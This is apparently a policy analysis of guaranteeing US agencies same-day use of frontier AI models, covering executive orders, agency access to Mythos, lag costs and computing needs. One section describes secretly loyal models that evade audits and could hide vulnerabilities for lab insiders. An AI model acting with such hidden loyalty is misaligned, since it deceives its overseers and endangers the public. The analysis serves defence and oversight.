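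Let s be a new model's score on the benchmark, B the best score of any other model in the company, and T the score at which a model counts as covered. The paper's general rule requires disclosure when s ≥ B. The second option also requires the model to be covered, or likely to be, so the company must give the agencies access when s ≥ B and s ≥ T. Suppose T is 60 and B is 70. The company must then give access to a new model that scores 72 but not to one that scores 65, even though 65 is above the government's threshold for concern. Withholding the lower-scoring model is sensible if the agencies already have the model that scored 70, but not if their access to that model ended after 30 days.

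A company may not know when it has reached the threshold. The director of the NSA decides which models are covered, according to Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026). The benchmarks and thresholds are classified, according to Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026). Unless the company has cleared staff who can run the benchmark, it may have to hand over a model to learn whether it is covered. The institute's phrase about models "likely to become covered if tested" helps, but it relies on the company to guess honestly. Secrecy also keeps outsiders from checking whether the thresholds are set correctly. A project described in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026) would add independent assessment to the process.

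A model still in training is a difficult case. Developers save many copies of it, called checkpoints, as training proceeds. Once one checkpoint beats the company's best model, most later ones will too. If the company saves one every day for another six weeks, a literal reading could require about 42 handovers. It would be more practical to hand over the first qualifying checkpoint and then update the government's copy whenever staff move to a newer one. Early checkpoints may score poorly because the company has not yet trained them to follow instructions or use tools, so a model could pass the threshold only shortly before staff start to use it.

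If a company trains a specialised copy of its model to hack, that copy will probably beat the original on a cyber benchmark, and the government would then be due access to it. The company could avoid this duty by testing the copy with poor prompts or tools. Better tools can also make an old model much more capable without changing its weights. In its *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (May 2026), Americans for Responsible Innovation recommended reviewing developers instead of individual models because abilities also come from computing power and the software around a model. A right of access could likewise cover the whole system that staff use, including its tools.

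The trigger works worst for models whose strengths lie outside cyber operations. If a model were exceptionally good at political strategy but scored 50 on the cyber benchmark, the company would never have to disclose it, even though the argument from insider power is strongest for abilities like strategy. The institute wants similar benchmarks for other dangerous capabilities, such as biological weapons, once those capabilities are advanced enough. However, strategy and persuasion are hard to score, and building a reliable benchmark could take longer than building the next model. A trigger based on internal use would avoid this problem, because nobody would have to predict which abilities matter.

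A company that has never released a model, such as Safe Superintelligence, is easier to cover in principle. Its first model is the best it has, so the general rule applies at once. But the rule would also apply to the first model of any tiny start-up, however weak. Adding the covered threshold would exclude the start-ups, although someone would still have to test each model. Thresholds based on size are easier to check. ARI's August plan covers developers that have begun training a model with at least 10^26 floating-point operations (basic steps of arithmetic) and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Anthropic would apply its own proposed rules to models above 10^25 operations from companies with more than $500 million in AI revenue or more than $1 billion in AI research spending. A secretive company with no revenue would escape Anthropic's rules until its research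 spending passed $1 billion, whereas ARI's could apply much sooner.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei has since announced an experiment in which Anthropic would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research to make AI more capable. Under the institute's rule, agencies should have the model by the start of the wait. They could then spend two weeks repairing their networks before Anthropic started using the model to build a successor. If the wait freed some computing power that researchers would otherwise use, it might also make access cheaper.

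A carelessly worded trigger based on internal use could produce a worse result. If "use" meant use for capabilities research, agencies would get the model on day 15, but staff might already have used it for other work, and a few insiders could have spent two weeks looking for flaws in government systems. To restrain insiders, the clock should start when anyone at the company can give the model a task, whatever the official purpose. Companies would reasonably ask for an exception so that a small team could first check that the model works. But that team would be the only people with access, so the exception would have to be short, and someone outside the team would need to see the logs.

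## What access do US agencies have today?

No US agency has an assured right to use a model from the day a lab's own staff start using it. Two documents that President Trump signed in June 2026 aim to improve agencies' access, but neither requires a company to share an internal model. Executive Order 14409 created the voluntary 30-day window of early access to models with strong cyber abilities. National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11) orders military and intelligence agencies to catch up with what the public can already use. Some agencies have reportedly used models that the public could not get, though almost everything known about this comes from anonymous sources.

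### Executive Order 14409

The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), is mainly about protecting computer networks. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA had until August 1 to develop the classified cyber benchmark and set a threshold on it. The NSA director decides which models are covered, after consulting the national cyber director, the president's assistant for science and technology, the CISA director and others.

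The same agencies had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer could:

1. ask the government whether a model under development is a covered frontier model;
2. give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release it to "other trusted partners";
3. work with the government to choose those partners.

These are all optional for the developer. Trump also ruled out using this part of the order to create a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing models. An agency therefore can't cite the order to demand a model, or to delay a release until it gets one. But Congress could still pass a law requiring access, and the administration has powers outside the order, such as the export controls it imposed on Anthropic's models ten days later.

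The order leaves open what happens after the 30 days. The phrase "other trusted partners" suggests that the government is a trusted partner too, in which case agencies could perhaps keep the model once banks and utilities get it. The order also leaves open what officials may do with a model during the 30 days, because access is subject to conditions on use and confidentiality. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the period as a chance for the government to examine new systems and probe their value for cyber attack and defence. That sounds more like testing a model than using it for an agency's daily work.

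Another part of the order is more clearly about operational use. Trump told CISA to help federal agencies, state and local authorities, and operators of critical infrastructure get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate". Those operators include rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. This would spread defensive use far more widely than the 30-day window does, but the order sets no deadline for providing the models, so CISA could comply even if a hospital received one months after its release.

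The order also provides no new money, and the Congressional Research Service notes that agencies must pay for these tasks from existing funds. The Treasury, for instance, had not specifically requested 2027 funding for a new clearinghouse meant to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of fixes. The Congressional Research Service also warns that major developers may decline to take part.

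### NSPM-11 and parity with the public

On June 5, Trump signed the White House's *NATIONAL SECURITY PRESIDENTIAL MEMORANDUM/NSPM-11* (2026). It applies to what he calls the national security enterprise, meaning the Department of War (his administration's name for the Defense Department), the intelligence agencies, and any other agency with a national security role. In it, Trump blames earlier administrations for bureaucracy that slowed AI adoption and for dangerous dependence on single vendors. The memo is meant to get better AI to soldiers and intelligence staff faster, from several companies. It also covers computing facilities, hiring, and contract terms to stop vendors from disabling systems.

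Its most specific instruction on access required the Secretary of War, the Director of National Intelligence and the heads of agencies with intelligence units to revise their purchasing rules within 120 days so that they could quickly acquire the most advanced models. That deadline passed on October 3. The stated goal is "closing the capability gap" between the public and the national security workforce.

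It may seem odd that spies and soldiers would have worse AI than the public. But anyone can start using a new public model on the day it comes out, whereas an analyst who works on a classified network has to wait for the agency to buy the model, check its security and install it. An agency's delay behind lab insiders therefore has two parts:

agency's delay = time from internal use to public release + time from public release to agency use

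Suppose the public gets a model two months after the lab's staff, roughly the lead estimated for Anthropic in 2026, and an agency takes another four months to install it. The agency is then six months behind the staff. Even if the procurement reform worked perfectly and removed the four-month delay, the agency would get the model when the public does, two months after the staff. Guaranteed government use is meant to remove those two months.

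Another, more ambitious passage of the memo calls for partnerships with industry that make "the most advanced frontier models broadly available to national security professionals without delay". Read literally, this includes models that companies have not released, so an official could cite it when asking for an internal model. However, the passage is a statement of policy that depends on the company's agreement, and the instruction that has a deadline compares agencies with the public. Agencies also can't procure a model that its developer refuses to sell.

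The rules differ widely. For example, suppose a company's staff start using a model on March 1, and the company plans to release it to trusted partners on May 1 and to the public on June 1.

| Rule | When agencies get the model | If the company never shares the model with any outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed government use | March 1 | Same day as the staff |
| Executive Order 14409 | April 1 at the earliest, if the model is covered and the company volunteers it | No date to count back from |
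| Parity with the public under NSPM-11 | June 1, if purchasing and installation take no time | Never |

Under the order, insiders would have the model to themselves for at least a month, even if the company cooperated fully. The order also applies only to models with strong cyber abilities. Only the memo would apply to other models, and agencies could expect access to them no earlier than the public.

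Trump also ordered a classified annex to the memo on sensitive issues, due within 90 days, which could include arrangements for unreleased models. Such arrangements might work, but legislators and voters would have trouble checking whether agencies had caught up with the labs or were relying on the labs' claims.

The emphasis on several vendors could help check insiders, although Trump presents it as a matter of supply. Officials could compare models from different companies and would be less exposed if one company cut them off.

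### The unpublished framework

The administration finished the order's voluntary framework on time but didn't publish it. On August 3, Constantin reported that the White House would not disclose what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that officials discussed it at the White House on August 4 with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies, which agreed to the arrangement. One of Nolan's sources said that only a handful of companies were in the briefing room. The text was still secret on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

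Everything known about the framework's terms comes from leaks. It reportedly covers closed models (those whose weights the developer does not release) that are state of the art and pose a national security risk. A person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that officials had not clearly defined either "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". Several officials from across the administration would run the review, rather than a single agency.

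*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported that the framework exempts models with openly published weights. The exemption does little to limit government access after release, since any agency can download the model and run it. Before release, though, only the developer's staff can use the model, as with a closed model, and the framework gives officials no means of access.

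A model that a company keeps for its own staff could easily meet all three reported conditions. In practice, it would probably still not be covered, because officials want models that are nearly ready for launch, and an internal model never reaches that stage. Outsiders can't confirm this without the text. They would also need the text to tell whether agencies may use a submitted model for their own work and whether agencies must give it up after 30 days.

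*A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that a coalition of groups from the left and right has asked the White House to publish the framework, and that officials largely left open-source developers out of the preview. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Nolan that the administration was creating a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". The order explicitly bans using the framework for licensing, but his complaint has some basis, because a company that depends on the government's goodwill may treat a voluntary review as compulsory.

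There may be good reasons to keep the exact benchmark secret. Publishing it would help foreign governments learn what US officials worry about, and would let companies tune a model to score just below the threshold. Those reasons don't apply to how long agencies keep a model or what they may do with it, so the administration could publish those terms while keeping the benchmark classified.

### Who gets the models early

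The order says developers and the government choose trusted partners together. By mid-July the administration was dictating which companies could get new models from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI had just released GPT-5.6 Sol, which observers thought might rival Mythos at finding software flaws.

Companies badly want to be on the list of trusted partners, which lets them use the most advanced models before the public. But The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* reported widespread confusion about the programme, and Nolan found that neither the public nor much of the industry knew who was on the list.

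Choosing the partners gives the White House a good deal of power over the labs, but it does not guarantee that government agencies can use the models themselves. The choice still affects how well the state can restrain insiders. If the partners include companies that run power grids and payment systems, those companies can repair their own networks before an insider attacks them, which government agencies could not easily do for them.

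However, if officials can remove any partner that displeases them, the partners become less independent of the government. Forethought's case for having several holders depends on that independence. Project Glasswing had the same weakness when Anthropic chose the partners.

### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord in late September on internal controls, audits and board oversight. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. Good internal controls could restrain insiders directly, for example by recording what staff do with an internal model and having someone else review the logs. Under such an accord, though, the companies largely police themselves.

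On October 4 Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate federal policy on AI. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, director of the Office of Personnel Management. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

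The task force adopted a charter on October 15 that gives it until about February 12, 2027 to work out how the government should handle AI. It asked the president's council of science advisers to report on three kinds of risk: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability" (Gold 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). The last topic could include what insiders do with unreleased models, but none of the three is about agencies' own use of those models.

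According to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, Michael's job is to build a system for labs to warn the government early about breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards) and similar problems. The task force's first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Task force leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate late notification, but did not discuss new laws or rules at the first meeting.

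The task force has mostly asked for information so far, but it is well placed to ask for more because Clayton is one of the officials NSPM-11 ordered to improve the purchasing of advanced models, and Michael works for another. Clayton and Michael could recommend that the early-warning system also notify agencies when a company starts using a new model internally, so that agencies would at least know when they could start requesting it.

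### Which agencies have used restricted models?

Some government access is publicly documented. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of the Commerce Department that houses CAISI, made agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to receive major new models for testing before and after their public release. The Congressional Research Service notes that these agreements left out some frontier companies and did not require the results to be made public.

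The Pentagon has arranged operational use on a larger scale. In May 2026 it announced agreements with eight frontier AI companies, including SpaceX, OpenAI and Google, to put their AI on classified networks, according to GovWin's *The Latest Federal AI Developments Impacting Contractors*. Such agreements can shorten the wait between a model's public release and its use on classified work, but they don't entitle the Pentagon to models that a company still reserves for its own staff.

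Anthropic's Mythos is the best test of whether agencies can get access to models the public can't, because Anthropic gave it to selected partners but didn't release it publicly. In early March the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, after the company refused to let governments use its models for domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. Agencies and defence contractors had six months to stop using its products. But by mid-April the White House was trying to arrange access to Mythos.

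On April 14, Gregory Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, told Cabinet departments in a memo that his office was setting up protections so that agencies could start using Mythos. CSO Online's *White House moves to give federal agencies access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos* (2026) describes the memo, which Bloomberg obtained, and notes that it did not commit any agency to using the model. The reasons for wanting access were much like those for guaranteed use. Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) explains that the Energy and Treasury departments help protect the power grid and the financial system, and that Mythos could show them where companies and local governments were vulnerable.

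The NSA already had Anthropic's Mythos Preview, according to anonymous sources in Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (April 19, 2026). Anthropic had given the model to about 40 organisations but named only 12, and one source said the NSA was among the unnamed ones. It was unclear how the NSA was using the model, though most organisations with access used it to look for flaws in their own networks. Reuters could not immediately verify the story, according to its report *National Security Agency is using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist, Axios reports* (2026).

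In June, another report alleged that the NSA was using Mythos for offensive cyber operations and that about six Anthropic engineers were working inside the agency (recounted in Ferreira 2026, *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims*). If this is right, the NSA was using the model for its own work and not only testing it. But breaking into foreign networks does little to protect American networks from a lab insider. The engineers could make the agency much better at using Mythos, but they would also make it more dependent on the company it might someday have to restrain.

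Later that month, parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5, according to *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (DiMolfetta, 2026). The government's own restrictions apparently caused the loss, not a refusal by Anthropic, so a legal right to demand a model from the company would not have helped the NSA. To guarantee access, the government would also need to prevent its own disputes with a company from cutting off the agencies that rely on its models.

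CISA, which defends civilian government networks, got Anthropic's Mythos model later than the NSA. Axios' *CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported on April 21 that the agency had no access, though private companies such as JPMorgan Chase did. By July, sources had told Reuters that a CISA team was scanning government software with Mythos and had found many vulnerabilities, according to CPO Magazine's *Inside Sources Claim CISA is Using Mythos to Find Security Vulnerabilities*. The team performs security assessments and simulated attacks for other agencies, and much of its work with Mythos reportedly focused on code that the government maintains. That work is similar to what advocates of guaranteed use have in mind.

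Both agencies probably used Mythos. Several outlets reported it over three months, and the accounts fit the White House's known efforts to arrange access. The details are much less certain. Different outlets may have relied on some of the same people, and an agency that uses a banned company's product has a reason not to confirm it. It is unclear how many staff had the model, how much computing power they received, and how many flaws they repaired.

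Even if every report is accurate, the agencies seem to have received Mythos at the same time as other selected customers, or after them. None of the reports suggests that officials could use it as soon as Anthropic's staff did. The reports concern Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, and do not establish that any agency has done its own work with later models such as Mythos 5.2.

By the end of the year, the NSA may have been working more closely with the labs than the June documents require. VandeHei's December article on the cryptographic discoveries described the agency as examining unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows. But examining a model is not operational use, and such an arrangement would last only as long as both the companies and the White House wanted it.

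## Does the same model give a government the same power as the lab?

An agency that gets a new model on the same day as the lab's staff has only one of the things that make insiders powerful. The lab also decides how much computing power each user gets, what the model refuses and what replaces it. *Model access for third-parties* (2026), a post by Cleo Nardo on the forum LessWrong, lists five sources of the gap in model access between a leading lab's staff and everyone else. Nardo was writing about safety researchers, auditors and similar groups, and left out governments because they probably have their own leverage over the labs. The list is still useful for judging guaranteed government use, which would remove two of the five sources almost by definition and the other three only if the terms are good.

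### Five sources of the gap

Nardo considers non-release the most serious gap. A company may keep its best model to itself for good, or share it only with partners such as the military. Nardo gave perhaps a 10% chance that Mythos-level models would be the last generation on general sale. One reader asked how companies would then keep their revenue growing. A possible answer in the discussion was that they could still sell cheaper and better-tuned models while keeping the largest new ones internal. Guaranteed use would close this gap, provided that officials know the model exists and the right covers the largest version. If the right did not cover that version, a company could meet its duty with a smaller model trained to imitate it.

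Guaranteed use would also remove most of the deployment lag, the time between a model's internal use and its release, but not an agency's own delay in installing the model. Nardo expected public models to trail internal ones by three to six months, longer than the two months measured at Anthropic. Nardo also expected the lag to grow, mainly because slow-moving governments would have more say over releases.

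The wording of the right would determine whether government users are exempt from the public version's safeguards. Nardo expected safeguards to matter little, but several people who replied had already run into them. One, who works on methods for controlling AI, called cyber safeguards a huge issue. A researcher at Forethought said Fable blocked strategy work reasonably often. Government users could have more trouble than either, because an agency looking for security flaws in its own network makes much the same requests as a criminal trying to break in. Companies can choose to supply less restricted versions, as OpenAI did when it let METR test GPT-5.6 Sol before release. A government could also narrow the gap between its access and the lab's by requiring safeguards on internal use. Nardo notes that companies may do this anyway if they worry about rogue employees.

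Costs and rate limits could prevent a government from using the model enough, even if it has access to the same one as the lab. Nardo is optimistic that well-funded outsiders could pay for heavy use if companies sold it without a markup. But if the government's right to access doesn't specify an amount of use, the company can decide how much officials can do with the model.

The last source is elicitation, getting the best performance out of a model through prompting, tools or further training. Lab staff can retrain a model for a particular job, and outsiders often can't. Nardo doubts that this matters much, because a model tuned for the lab's own tasks should also do well on similar work elsewhere. It could matter more to an agency whose work is very different from the lab's. Nardo suggests that outsiders in this position write tests or training tasks and ask the company to improve the model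 on them, but an intelligence agency can't easily hand over tasks based on secret material.

### What the lab keeps

Even with an unrestricted model and plenty of computing power, an agency would depend on the lab for the next model. The lab has the training code, the data, the results of past experiments and the researchers who know what to try next, and it can use the current model to develop its successor. The agency would match the lab only until that successor is ready. Each new model gives the lab another opportunity to delay access or supply a weaker version.

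Lab staff also know which kinds of software vulnerability the model tends to miss and which tricks get past its safeguards. Insiders with another way of finding vulnerabilities, such as a specially trained copy of the model, could look for the kinds that the standard model misses, which officials using the standard model have probably left unfixed. A right of access that included the company's internal test results could reduce this advantage.

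A company that runs the model on its own computers can also change it at any time. In June 2026, Anthropic had a policy that could secretly make some answers worse when users appeared to be training competing AI systems. Many researchers objected to the secrecy, and Anthropic reversed the policy (Konwinski 2026, *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*). Konwinski mainly objects that the company assumed the decision was its own to make. Anthropic aimed the policy at competitors, but a company could use the same method on a government agency, which might not notice that its answers had become worse than those the company's own staff received.

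An agency could detect a general decline by giving the model the same private test problems every week. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report on tampering with AI systems, also describes lost ability as relatively easy to detect with benchmarks and monitoring. A decline limited to a few topics would be harder to detect, because the test problems would have to cover those topics. A contract could forbid unannounced changes, and an agency with its own copy of the weights could prevent them.

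Access may also differ within the company. A reply to Nardo's post warns that labs may restrict their best models to fewer and fewer employees, possibly in a secret group. Forethought expects that chief executives could demand unmonitored use and direct more computing power to their own projects. Officials with the same access as an ordinary engineer would still have less than the people they most need to check. Most officials would also have less practice with the models than engineers do.

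### What a lag costs when progress speeds up

Guaranteed use is most valuable if a short delay means a large loss of capability. Nardo illustrates this with figures from the *AI Futures Model* (2025). The AI Futures Project, a research group, built the model to predict when AI will reach milestones such as the full automation of coding. The figures show how much AI speeds up research on AI software, so 9x means nine times as fast as without AI.

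| Date in the forecast | Best internal model | Model three months behind | Model six months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2028 | 2.8x | 2x (a guess) | 1.5x (a guess) |
| February 2029 | 84x | 9x | 3.3x |
| May 2029 | 1,700x | 84x | 9x |

In June 2028, the leading company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. By February 2029, AI is at least as good as the top human experts at almost all intellectual work, and by May it is much better than any of them.

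In February 2029, a software research project that would take a year without AI would take insiders a little over four days. It would take researchers with a model three months behind about 41 days, and those with a model six months behind almost 16 weeks.

The table has no column for two months, the lag measured at Anthropic in 2026, but its other figures can be used to estimate an upper limit on the speed-up at that lag. If the speed-up grew by the same factor each month, from 9x to 84x over three months, that factor would be about 2.1. A user two months behind would then have a speed-up of 84/2.1², or about 19x. Growth in the forecast is faster towards the end of the three months, so the forecast's figure would be lower. Insiders would therefore be at least four times as fast as people two months behind.

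Lag costs more in this forecast because growth itself speeds up. Let U(t) be the speed-up from the best internal model at time t, and let d be the lag. The insiders' advantage is then

U(t) / U(t − d)

If U grows by the same percentage every month, this ratio stays constant, and a three-month lag is as big a disadvantage in 2029 as in 2026. The ratio rises only if the percentage rises. In Nardo's table, the advantage over a user three months behind rises from 1.4 in June 2028 to 9 in February 2029 and 20 in May 2029, because insiders are using AI to build better AI.

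Small changes in assumptions can shift such forecasts substantially. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticised the AI Futures Model for depending heavily on one parameter, which sets whether time horizons grow faster than exponentially. Changing that parameter could move the predicted date of fully automated coding from 2028 to 2049.

*Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) describes how the AI Futures Project revised its model in the summer. The model now relies most on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. The new version also accounts for the time a company needs to train an AI model before it benefits from better software, and has a somewhat slower take-off, the period of very rapid progress after AI automates coding.

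The newer figures allow a second lag calculation. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, estimated coding uplift at 2x, expected the part above 1 to double every five months, and thought AI would be able to do all coding at about 20x. On that trend, when insiders reach 20x, someone three months behind has

1 + 19 × 2^(−3/5) ≈ 13.5x

and someone six months behind has about 9.3x. The three-month lag costs a third of the speed-up, compared with about nine-tenths in Nardo's figures for February 2029. However, Kokotajlo's trend predicts only when AI will be able to do all coding. The steepest growth in Nardo's table comes later, when AI is also better than people at deciding which research to do. Governments therefore can't rely on the milder result to last.

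The dates are uncertain too. One of the AI Futures Project's forecasters gives only a 60% chance of fully automated coding by January 2030, whereas a comparison with the group's older scenario, *AI 2027*, points to mid-2027. METR estimated that Anthropic's progress was already about twice as fast in October 2026. METR's measure is broader than Nardo's, but Nardo's table doesn't reach 2x until about March 2028, so the early part of Nardo's forecast may be more than a year too late.

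The table probably overstates what most agencies would lose. Nardo expects this for outsiders in general, because their work gains less from AI than software research does. A diplomat might hardly notice that a model was three months old, but a team defending a network might notice a good deal, because finding flaws in code is much closer to the work the forecast describes.

Each month of lag would matter less if the lab's research were slower. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, modelled Amodei's proposed waiting period of 60 to 90 days and estimated that it would delay full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months.

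### Relying on a model that insiders built

The government's copy might also have been trained to be secretly loyal to a lab executive. Guaranteed use could then spread an AI loyal to that executive through the agencies that are supposed to restrain the executive.

Forethought describes how this could happen without anyone else knowing. A chief executive orders the company's AI systems to make the next generation loyal to the executive. That generation does the same to its successor, and eventually the government installs one of the descendants. Officials might inspect it carefully, but the tampering would have happened generations earlier, and the model could work hard to pass their tests.

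A disloyal model could do a lot of damage while seeming helpful. Banerjee and Aarne imagine intelligence analysts whose AI systematically underestimates an adversary, and coding agents that put subtle vulnerabilities into critical infrastructure. If an agency asked such a model to search its networks for flaws, the model might report 99 real ones and omit a hundredth for the insiders to use. If it did this in each of the ten systems in the earlier hypothetical attack, the insiders could get into all ten even if officials repaired every reported flaw.

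Researchers have already produced simple versions of secretly loyal models. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al.) reports that people can train secret loyalties into open-weight models in ways that evade outside audits. It also mentions a deployed frontier model that systematically consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. This is much milder than plotting on someone's behalf, but officials who used the model for policy advice would want to know about it.

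According to *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, another LessWrong post, the serious danger will probably begin once AI can do AI research on its own and so pass a loyalty on to new models without further human help. Until then, a plotter would need great technical skill, and later training might remove the loyalty. This is a reason to worry more about the models of the next few years than about the ones agencies used in 2026.

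Independent audits could help, but auditors need more than permission to use the model. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) found that black-box tests mostly missed loyalties planted in small open models, while checks of the training data caught them. A right of operational use would not let officials see that data. Banerjee and Aarne recommend protecting the systems used for training, tracing where training data came from, examining finished models and monitoring them in use. They consider all four significantly underdeveloped.

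Forethought adds that auditors may miss a loyalty because their AI is weaker than the company's. Guaranteed use would give auditors the company's best model, but they would then rely on a suspect model to investigate itself.

Auditors could test a model for secret loyalty to each person it might serve, because the number of candidates is fairly small. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* estimates about 25 high-priority candidates, including lab executives and senior officials in the US and adversarial states. Adding all the lab insiders who can reach the training systems brings the total to between 500 and 2,000.

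The same post points out that plotters who use AI to do the tampering must tell it what to do in nearly plain language. An auditor who reads those instructions might discover the plot without understanding the model's inner workings, if executives can't delete the logs. Amodei has proposed that every frontier company give embedded evaluators roughly the access its employees have, and Lifland supports the idea. Evaluators with that access could read the logs.

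Governments could also buy from several companies. A model has a loyalty only if someone planted it, so a loyalty in Anthropic's model probably won't appear in OpenAI's or Google's. Officials could give all three models the same problem, let them check one another's work and investigate the discrepancies.

For example, suppose each of three models independently has a 5% chance of being disloyal. A government with one supplier has a 5% chance of relying entirely on a disloyal model. With three, the chance that all are disloyal is 0.05³, or about 0.01%, but the chance that at least one is disloyal rises to about 14%. Using several suppliers therefore helps most when officials compare the models on the same work. If the Treasury, the NSA and CISA each used a different model and never compared results, the government would be more likely to have a disloyal model somewhere, though fewer agencies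 would depend on it.

Comparing models from different suppliers works best when the task is to find flaws. Officials can repair any flaw that at least one model reports, so one model's omission does no harm if another model reports the flaw. Comparison is less useful for political advice, because honest models may also give different answers. It also protects officials only up to the ability of the best honest model. If only the leading lab's model can find a flaw and it doesn't report it, the other suppliers' models won't reveal the omission.

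That limit matters more if one company pulls far ahead, which is more likely than not according to the LessWrong post. Forethought warns that such a company could become the main supplier of AI for developing military systems and the only organisation with enough expertise to vet its own product.

US policy both encourages and threatens supplier diversity. NSPM-11 favours buying from several vendors, but it also tells agency heads to end agreements with companies whose "pattern of conduct" is inconsistent with administration policy, as the law firm Crowell & Moring explains in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026). When agencies drop a supplier, they have one fewer model for comparison, and they may lose one they need. The White House sought access to Anthropic's Mythos about a month after the Pentagon blacklisted the company.

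### Does a check need parity?

A government has powers that a lab lacks, even if the lab has the best model. It can arrest people, demand records, search offices, prosecute executives and, as a last resort, send soldiers to a data centre. Its intelligence agencies, acting within the law, may learn of a plot from intercepted messages or informants. It can also restrain a company without using the company's model, as happened with the export controls on Fable.

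A check on the leading lab may not require capability parity, in which government can do whatever the lab can with AI. Officials only need to notice a serious attempt to abuse a model and stop it in time. An older model is probably good enough to search logs of what staff asked a newer one to do. It may also be good enough to check many of the lab's claims, since verifying a result is often easier than discovering it. Defending a network may require much closer to parity, because an older model can miss flaws that the newest one finds. Even then, officials can disconnect a critical system while they look for the problem.

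The lag a government can safely tolerate can change quickly, though. Suppose the state's other advantages are sufficient as long as AI makes insiders no more than five times as effective as officials. Five is an invented number, and research speed is only a rough stand-in for power. In Nardo's table, a government three months behind would be safe in June 2028, when insiders are 1.4 times as fast as officials, but not in February 2029, when they are nine times as fast. On Kokotajlo's trend, a three-month lag never makes insiders more than about 1.5 times as fast, so the government would remain safe for as long as the trend held.

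Legal and military powers also take time to use. If a court needs a week to issue an order, insiders working 84 times as fast as usual could do 19 months' worth of software research in that week.

A government could hold the lab back instead of catching up with it. Amodei has proposed letting the government block internal training and deployment, as well as commercial releases, when the risk to the public is unacceptable. Lifland sees many serious problems with this but prefers it to trusting companies to weigh the public's risks against their own benefits. A government with this power wouldn't need to match everything the lab could do, although officials who worked with the models could better judge when to use the power.

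Giving a government the lab's best model also carries a risk, because a government with that model and an army is much stronger than the lab. Nardo is a little worried about governments having much better access than the public. A government that relied on its legal powers and a slightly older model might restrain the lab well enough and be easier for everyone else to restrain.

In 2026 the lag itself probably still mattered little. By Kokotajlo's estimates, a two-month delay reduced a coding speed-up of 2x to about 1.8x, a small disadvantage for an institution that can subpoena and prosecute. Hacking is the main exception. Nardo nevertheless wants outsiders to push for equal access while the gap is still small, because the arrangements companies make now may be hard to change later.

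## How much computing power would government use need?

An agency with the right to use a lab's best model could still get little out of it, because the model needs specialised chips to run and there may not be enough of them. How much computing power an agency needs depends heavily on the job. A quick check of 1,000 government networks might cost about $168,000. Repeating one of OpenAI's recent research projects might cost millions, and would take a year if the agency could run only 100 copies of the model at once.

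### Copies, speed and divisible work

For long jobs, people usually run a model as an agent, which works through a task by itself with tools such as a programming environment. If a job divides perfectly, then

total output = number of agents × speed of each agent × hours

Searching many separate programs for flaws comes close to this ideal, because agents can work on different programs without waiting for one another. Other jobs have a part that agents can't share, since each step needs the result of the step before. If one agent would need T hours for a job, and a fraction s of it has to happen in order, then n agents need

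T × (s + (1 − s)/n)

hours. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law.

Suppose a job would take one AI agent 1,000 hours. If the work can be split perfectly among agents, an agency with 100 agents needs ten hours and a lab with 10,000 needs six minutes. If 5% of the job has to be done in order, the agency needs about 60 hours and the lab about 50, even though the lab has a hundred times as many agents.

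On jobs like that, the speed of each agent matters more than the number of agents. A company can usually make each agent faster by letting fewer users share a machine, which makes every answer more expensive. If lab staff had agents twice as fast as the agency's, they would finish in 25 hours, and the agency couldn't catch up by adding agents. A right of use should therefore specify speed as well as quantity.

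The formula is optimistic about large groups, because agents also duplicate work and spend time on messages to one another.

### The dispute over Mythos

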